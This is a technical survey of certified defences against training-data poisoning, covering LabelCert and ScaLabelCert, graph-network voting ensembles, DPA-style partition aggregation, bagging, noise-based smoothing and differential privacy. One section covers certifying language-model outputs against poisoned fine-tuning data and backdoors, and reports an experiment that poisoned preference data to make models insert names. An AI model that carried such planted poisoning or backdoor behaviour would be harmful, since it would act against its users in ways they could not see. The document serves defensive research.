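Certifying a trained neural network requires describing what training does with each labelling. LabelCert, the method Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues introduce in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, does this exactly for networks so wide that training has a simple mathematical form.

It relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one example affects the output for another. For examples i and j, it multiplies the gradients of the network's two outputs parameter by parameter, adds up the products, and averages the total over random starting values:

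Q_ij = average of ∇f(i) · ∇f(j).

A small training step on example j changes the output for example i in proportion to this product. The wider the network, the less each parameter has to move during training. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training. The outcome then depends only on the labels and the kernel, which doesn't depend on the labels.

With the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights in the last layer, the trained network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, that uses Q to measure similarity. Its score for a test input t is

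α₁y₁Q_t1 + … + α_m y_m Q_tm,

where yᵢ is the label of example i, +1 or −1, and αᵢ is a weight that training sets between 0 and a chosen limit C. The sign of the score is the prediction.

Suppose two training examples are both labelled +1, with Q₁₁ = Q₂₂ = 1, Q₁₂ = 0.5 and C = 1. Training gives each a weight of 2/3. If the test input has kernel values 0.6 and 0.5 with the two examples, its score is 0.73. Flipping the second label raises both weights to 1 and lowers the score to 0.1, so the prediction stays positive. Flipping the first label instead gives a score of −0.1, which makes the prediction negative. The kernel is the same in all three cases, but a flip changes the weights of both examples, so a verifier can't simply reverse one sign in the original sum.

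### Training as conditions on the weights

LabelCert avoids retraining by using the conditions that the final weights must meet. For each training example, multiply its score by its label. One of three things must be true:

- the result is at least 1 and the weight is 0;
- the result is exactly 1 and the weight is between 0 and C;
- the result is at most 1 and the weight is C.

In the example, the result is 1 for both clean examples, and their weights are between the limits. After either flip, the result is 0.5 and the weights are at the limit.

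The programme uses two 0/1 variables per example to record which condition applies and a third for the label, or 3m in total. It describes only the end point of training, as Costa and colleagues' formulation does for logistic regression. Some constraints multiply a label by a weight, but because the label is two-valued and the weight is bounded, linear inequalities can replace the product exactly. This wouldn't work if features were poisoned, since the kernel entries would also be unknown. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same kernel against poisoned features and has to relax the resulting products, so its method is sound but incomplete.

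The solver again uses branch and bound to search for the labelling within the budget that pushes the score furthest against the clean prediction. The prediction is robust exactly when this labelling doesn't change it.

### One node or many at once

The experiments use graph neural networks, which combine each node's features with those of its neighbours. A typical dataset is Cora-ML, in which the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations and the labels are research topics. Only a few nodes have labels, which keeps the programme small. Cora-MLb, a version restricted to the two largest classes, has 20 labelled nodes, so its programme has 60 binary variables.

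A single-node certificate covers one prediction. The collective certificate, like the whole-run programme of Sosnin and colleagues, finds how many predictions a single poisoned labelling can change. It adds one 0/1 variable per test node.

The difference is large. With four of the 20 labels flipped, Sabanayagam and colleagues can't certify any single node for any of the architectures they tested. Since the method is exact, every node has some set of four flips that changes it. Yet no one set changes them all. For a standard graph convolutional network (GCN), the collective certificate guarantees that 43.6% of a sample of 50 nodes keep their predictions:

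| Flipped labels, out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes certified together | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |

The collective figure doesn't identify which nodes are safe, so it is more useful for judging overall reliability than for deciding whether to trust a particular prediction.

The share hardly falls between three and six flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus elsewhere but did not determine the cause. One possible explanation is that a few flips in the same direction can make the model predict the same class for every node. Nodes already predicted to be in that class keep their predictions, and changing those would require many flips in the other direction.

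Exact certificates can also be used to compare architectures, because differences in the results can't come from looser bounds for one of them. On synthetic graphs with 15% of labels flipped, removing the non-linear step from a GCN raised the collectively certified share from 48% to 82%. But the ranking of architectures varied by dataset.

Single-node certificates on Cora-MLb took seconds to minutes, while collective ones took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. Enumerating all 1,048,576 possible labellings of the 20 labels could be faster, although Sabanayagam and colleagues describe enumeration as infeasible beyond one or two flips. Training one SVM per labelling gives the predictions for all test nodes. At a thousand SVMs a second, a plausible speed for such tiny problems, this would determine robustness at every budget in about 17 minutes, both for single nodes and for the whole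 test set.

More labels and classes make enumeration impractical, but they also make the programme much larger. Citeseer, another citation network, has six classes and 120 training labels, which requires 2,165 binary variables. Each exact certificate still took at most about 30 minutes to compute. A GCN's certified accuracy falls from 66% to 10.7% with one flipped label and to zero with two.

Exact certification took too long on the seven-class Cora-ML dataset. A relaxed version, which took about 20 minutes per node, lets the attacker choose different label flips for each class's classifier, much as Abstract Gradient Training allows different poisoned examples for each parameter. The relaxation appears to lose little, since its results on Citeseer were at most about half a percentage point below the exact ones.

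### What exactness means for a finite network

The network is exactly equivalent to the SVM only at infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w neurons, the difference between the two scores is at most on the order of ln w / √w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Widening the network from 10,000 to 1,000,000 neurons reduces this bound by a factor of about seven.

To certify a finite network, the SVM's worst-case score would have to be further from zero than the maximum difference between the network's score and the SVM's. In the case with two training examples, a score of 0.1 after a flip would be enough only if the network's score were certain to be within 0.1 of the SVM's. Nobody can currently check this for a given network, because the theory gives the rate at which the difference shrinks as width grows, but not the constants in front of it. Sabanayagam and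 colleagues say that the certificate becomes incomplete when a network isn't wide enough. It could also be unsound, since a score slightly above zero for the SVM could be below zero for the network.

For a network of ordinary width, a LabelCert result is good evidence but not proof. But unlike the step-by-step certificates of Sosnin and colleagues, it doesn't depend on a random seed or data order, because the kernel averages over starting values.

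### Removing the dependence on labels

Mohgaonkar and colleagues make the SVM much easier to certify by choosing a small C. If C times the sum of |Q_ij| over all j is at most 1 for every training example i, then no example's label times its score can exceed 1. Setting every weight to C then meets the third condition whatever the labels are. In the example with two training examples, this holds when C is at most 2/3.

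The score is now a weighted vote in which each label counts in proportion to its kernel value with the test input, so finding the worst flips requires no solver. If five labels contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 to the clean prediction, the total is 1.2. Flipping a label subtracts twice its contribution, so flipping the first leaves 0.2 and flipping the second as well leaves −0.6. No other single flip lowers the total more than the first, so the prediction is robust to any one flip but not to two. This is a dominance bound like the one for nearest neighbours.

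ScaLabelCert works on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 and still certifies some predictions at 1,000 flipped labels. Its small C limits how closely the model can fit the data, which can reduce accuracy. Although the CIFAR10 model is called a neural network, the certified part has one hidden layer with no non-linear step, so it computes a linear function of its input features. Those features come from a separate network trained without labels, so a label-only attacker can't affect them.

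### When edges may be poisoned too

An attacker might also add or delete edges in a graph, for instance by creating false links between accounts. The tangent kernel of a graph network depends on the edges, so it would no longer be constant. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) certify a vote among many ordinary networks instead of using the kernel.

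The method divides the items at risk into k parts and trains one network on each. A hash of the node features, which are assumed to be clean, determines where each label or edge goes, so a poisoned item can't move any other item to a different part. If only labels are at risk, every network receives all the edges, and if only edges are at risk, every network receives all the labels. One flipped label, or one added or deleted edge, can then affect only one network's vote. When both are at risk, label flips and edge changes count toward the same budget, and replacing one edge with another counts as two changes.

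Large budgets require many parts, because k votes can tolerate at most k/2 changes. But graphs have too little data to divide into many parts. With 80 parts, each network has to learn seven classes from about ten of Cora-ML's 843 training labels. The vote's accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the data. Dividing the edges causes the same problem, since each of 800 parts would get only about ten of the 7,981 edges.

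Gosch and colleagues therefore let each part generate extra training data. The method first spreads the known labels along the edges to nearby nodes, then trains a network and adds its most confident predictions as labels. It also adds edges between nodes that the part's own network confidently places in the same class. Each part uses only its own share of the items at risk, so the extra data can't carry poison from one part to another. The extra data typically restores accuracy to between 70% and 80% when there is no attack.

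A network that ignores edges is immune to edge poisoning, so edge certificates are useful only if they certify a higher accuracy than such a network achieves. On Cora-ML, this baseline is 74%. Gosch and colleagues report that the edge certificates in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which also covers poisoned nodes and features, fall below it.

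Their own certificates exceed it, but each part has only ten real edges, so nearly all the information in the generated edges must come from features and labels. A network that discarded the real edges and generated its own in the same way would also be immune, and would be a stronger baseline.

The joint certificates are much weaker on small graphs, where splitting both labels and edges limits k to about ten and leaves hardly any certified accuracy against even one change. PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, allowed 250 parts. Generating edges takes too much computation on much larger graphs, and the approach assumes that connected nodes tend to share a class. Unlike LabelCert, it applies to networks of ordinary width and its guarantee is deterministic.

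## Voting ensembles and randomised training

Most of the verifiers described so far analyse how poisoned data could affect an existing learner. With Gosch and colleagues' vote among graph networks, the defender instead chooses a learner whose design limits the influence of each training example, so the proof doesn't need to search the candidate training sets. This approach also works for other kinds of data. The learner can be a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, or use random samples and noise.

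### One example, one vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced, works in three steps:

1. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of k parts.
2. The same learner trains a separate model on each part.
3. For a test input, each model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label with the lower number in a fixed list wins.

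The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that inserting or deleting an example changes only one part and can't move any other example. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values modulo k. Training must also be reproducible, or an unchanged part could produce a different model, so they sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

With up to n insertions and deletions, at most n votes can change. As in the margin certificate for nearest neighbours, each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two. If the winning label c has v_c votes, the prediction stays the same for up to

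⌊(v_c − max(v_j + t_j)) / 2⌋

changes. The maximum is over all other labels j, t_j is 1 if label j would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 models vote 33 to 17. If the winner also wins ties, the formula gives (33 − 17) / 2 = 8. Eight changed votes would produce a 25–25 tie, and the prediction would stand. If the runner-up wins ties, the result is (33 − 18) / 2 = 7.5, which rounds down to 7.

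Replacing an example counts as two changes because the original may be in one part of the training set and the new example in another, so a certificate for eight changes covers only four replacements. For attacks that only flip labels, Levine and Feizi sort the examples by their features and assign them to the parts in turn. An example whose label is flipped then stays in the same part, so the flip counts as one change.

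The proof makes no assumption about how poisoned data affects a model, so it holds for any deterministic learner, including a deep network. By contrast, certifying an unmodified training run requires bounding the network's parameters.

### What the ensemble costs

As with the graph networks, the limit of k/2 changes means that large budgets require many models, each trained on less data. In Levine and Feizi's original experiments on CIFAR10, with 50 parts of about 1,000 images, the average model was right 56% of the time and the vote 70%. At least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 56% and the certified number of changes to five. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right only 45% of the time.

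If an attacker can only flip labels, the training set can be split into far more parts, because every model can use features learned from all the unlabelled images. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was still 89%, and half of the images were certified against 392 flips.

The guarantee applies only to the ensemble, not to an ordinary model trained on all the data, so the user has to store all k models and run each one for every prediction.

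*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping training sets. It splits the data into kd small parts and copies each part into d of kd training subsets. With k = d = 3, there are nine models, each trained on about a third of the data. A poisoned example reaches three of them, the same share of the votes as in DPA with three parts. However, the attacker can no longer choose the affected models one at a time, and some of the three may already vote against the winner. The disadvantage is having to train d times as many models.

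There may be a limit to how much such designs can improve. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to classify an input reliably, and the training set has N examples. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/m poisoned examples, and DPA with that learner comes within a constant factor of this limit. For 50,000 examples and a learner that needs 100, the limit would be on the order of 500. The conjecture is unproven, and a constant factor can make a large difference in practice.

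### Models that survive more than one flip

DPA's formula assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method, EnsembleCert, instead calculates how many flips within a part it would take to switch that part's model to each of the other labels. It then finds the combination of switches that would change the overall winner with the fewest flips.

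For example, suppose five models vote 4–1, and switching the four majority models would take 3, 10, 12 and 20 flips respectively. DPA's formula certifies robustness to one flip. But the attacker needs to switch two models, which takes at least 3 + 10 = 13 flips, so the prediction is robust to 12 flips.

With more than two labels, finding the combination of vote switches that needs the least poisoning is a knapsack problem, because each model's vote can be switched in several ways that require different amounts of poisoning. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to find the least poisoning needed for any one rival label to overtake the original winner. If a third label ends up ahead of both, making that label overtake the winner would have needed no more poisoning. This reduces the calculation from exponential time to roughly the square of the number of models for each label.

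With strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its labels too closely, EnsembleCert certified more flips with fewer models. On CIFAR10, the median was 219 flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000. DPA's formula can certify at most five flips with ten models. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. With very weak regularisation, using more models improved robustness.

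Training a single model on all the data can work even better. On MNIST ones and sevens, a single model kept a certified accuracy close to 80% at a number of label flips that reduced the best ensemble's certified accuracy to zero. Splitting the data can therefore weaken a learner that already resists label flips. But the main results rely on the equivalence between very wide networks and kernel methods, and they do not cover inserted or altered images.

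### Certifying many predictions against one attack

LabelCert's collective certificates showed that separate certificates can underestimate how many predictions are safe together. The same is true of DPA, because the attacker has to choose one set of parts to corrupt for all the predictions.

Suppose five models classify three test inputs, with two possible labels and a vote of 3–2 each time. These models vote for the winning label:

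| Test input | Models voting for the winner |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 4 |

One inserted example can change any one of these predictions, so DPA certifies none of them. But no model is in all three majorities, so at least one prediction stays the same whichever model is corrupted. Which one depends on the attack. Corrupting model 3, for example, changes A and B but not C.

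*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) finds the largest number of predictions that one attack can change by solving an integer programme. Each model has a 0/1 variable, which is 1 if the attacker corrupts that model's data, and their sum cannot exceed the attacker's budget. For 50 models trained on 50,000 examples, there are 2⁵⁰ ways to set these variables, compared with 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ if each training example had its own variable.

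The problem is still NP-hard. Chen and colleagues first drop the predictions whose lead is too large for any attack within the budget to overturn. They then split the remaining test inputs into groups, solve each group separately and add up the damage. The total is a sound bound because it assumes the attacker can use the full budget on every group, which can only overstate the damage. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take longer to solve, and groups of one give the same bound as certifying each prediction separately.

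In 2022 experiments on CIFAR10, with 50 models and five insertions or deletions, certifying each prediction separately guaranteed 7,268 of 10,000 predictions. Certifying the whole test set together raised this to 7,428, and splitting it into groups raised it to 7,854. The groups did better because the solver ran out of time on the full problem and returned only a bound. The time limit was two seconds per vulnerable prediction, about an hour and a half in total.

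### Certifying generated text

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so changing one can alter everything that follows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends DPA to this setting by having the models vote on each token. The winning token goes into every model's context before the next vote.

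A response can have two guarantees. It is stable if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens, and valid if no such attack can make the ensemble produce a specified harmful response. To certify that the first ten tokens are stable, the verifier calculates how many changes each vote can tolerate and takes the smallest number. If the first token can't change, the models vote on the second in the same context as before, and the same reasoning applies to each token up to the tenth.

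Validity is often much easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 20 models choose the next token, with ten votes for "water", nine for "soap", one for another word and none for the harmful word "ammonia". Changing a single vote can replace "water" with "soap", so the token isn't stable. For "ammonia" to win, the attacker would have to change seven votes, taking four from "water" and three from "soap" to leave them with six each. The targeted certificate, which Ghitu and Wicker call Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this minimum by repeatedly taking votes from whichever token is leading.

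Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment certifies an assistant's choice of software tool. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on each part. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, forcing a different valid tool call would take at least 249 changes, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models. Ghitu and Wicker describe this as 0.5% of the training data. But their threat model counts insertions and deletions separately, so replacing an example takes two changes, and replacing about 125 examples, or 0.25%, could be enough.

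Running all 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per response on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of changes fell to 163. Voting on whole phrases instead of single tokens also saves time, but models that phrase the same answer differently then split the vote, which weakens the certificate.

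A second experiment used human preference data to train models of one to four billion parameters to give helpful and harmless answers. It had only 20 parts, so no stability certificate based on the vote margin could exceed ten changes. The ranges below cover three models:

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same | 86–95% of prompts | 45–70% | 10–46% |
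| Average number of tokens that stay the same | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| First token can't become the harmful one | 100% of prompts | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average length before the harmful response can be forced | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 | 8–9 |

Adding a run-off between the leading tokens extended the stable part of the response to about eight tokens for one change. Certifying prompts in batches of 100, as Chen and colleagues do for classifiers, raised the last figure in the table to 21–23 tokens. Ghitu and Wicker present this as protection for multi-turn conversations, where an attacker has to sustain the harmful answer.

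The ensembles also resisted an attack far larger than any certificate covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models insert particular names into their answers. In the most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% of the time on the ensemble. This is encouraging, but testing one known attack does not prove robustness.

All these certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Every model in an ensemble starts from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect all the votes.

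### Training on random samples

Randomised smoothing makes training random and predicts the label that the resulting model is most likely to output. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) does this with bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data. If a sample contains no poison, the attack doesn't affect the model trained on it.

Suppose an attacker replaces 60 of 60,000 images, and each model trains on 100 random draws. All 100 draws miss the poison with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The total variation distance, which is the largest possible difference in the probability of any outcome between clean and poisoned data, is therefore at most 0.095. At worst, the leading label loses 0.095 and the runner-up gains 0.095, so the prediction is safe if its lead is more than 0.19. The bound holds for every way of replacing 60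 images, so the verifier does not have to list the candidate training sets.

Computing the exact probabilities would require training on every possible sample. In practice, the defender trains a limited number of models and estimates the probabilities from their votes. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike DPA's.

### Adding noise against limited changes

Bagging assumes that a single poisoned image in a sample can change the resulting model completely. This is too pessimistic if the attacker can change each image only slightly. Rose and Oprea addressed this by adding random noise to the sampled images, which makes a small change hard to distinguish from the noise.

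They measure how far the attacker can shift the distribution of noisy training sets using f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the total variation distance. With 100 draws from 60,000 images, there are 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible samples. But for a given size of change, the bound depends only on s, the number of poisoned images in the sample, so the samples fall into 101 groups. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and changes of at most ε in Euclidean length, the bound on the total variation distance is

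Σ P(s) · [2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1].

Here P(s) is the probability of drawing s poisoned images, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the same 60 poisoned images and σ = 0.5, the results are:

| Largest change to each image | Bound on the distance | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.07 |

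This matches Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST with the same noise level. When the changes were limited to a length of 1, the certificates covered considerably more poisoned images than with bagging alone, but at a length of 2 the advantage almost disappeared. More noise would help against larger changes but also make the images harder to classify.

For backdoor attacks, the method also adds noise to the test image and replaces ε√s in the formula with √(ε²s + ε_t²), where ε_t is the largest change to the test image. If both limits are 0.5, the bound rises from 0.037 to 0.40, and the lead needed is about 0.79. Most of this increase comes from samples with no poisoned images, because the trigger still changes the test image. Other f-divergences can give tighter certificates than this simple calculation.

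Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR10, and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. On handwritten ones and sevens, they certified more than 45% of test images as correct against a backdoor attack with 2% of the training images poisoned. An earlier method, RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, certified almost nothing beyond 0.5% poisoning. However, a classifier that always predicted "one" would get about half of these images right under any attack, so 45% is not yet a useful guarantee.

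Randomly flipping labels helped only on tasks with two classes. The label is a model's only information about the correct answer, so changing it does more harm than adding noise to an image.

### Guarantees from private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the output of a computation, so it also limits the effect of a poisoned example. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this connection to certify DP-SGD, a private version of gradient descent. At each step, DP-SGD selects examples at random, clips their gradients and adds noise to the result. Existing privacy analyses bound how much inserting or deleting training examples can change the distribution of trained models.

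The same paper combines these bounds with noise on the test input to cover backdoors. It also treats DPA as a random choice among N models, of which an attacker can corrupt R. If δ is the privacy bound for the test noise at a given setting, the bound for the combination is

R/N + (1 − R/N)δ.

With 100 models, five changes and δ = 0.1, this is 0.145. The paper also counts replacing an example as one change, but if a hash assigns examples to parts, the replacement can affect two models and should count as two.

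Certifying DP-SGD still requires training many models to estimate the probabilities. For a budget of R insertions or deletions, the verifier must also check R + 1 combinations, from all insertions to all deletions, because handling these combinations separately gives a tighter bound than a single worst case for the whole budget.
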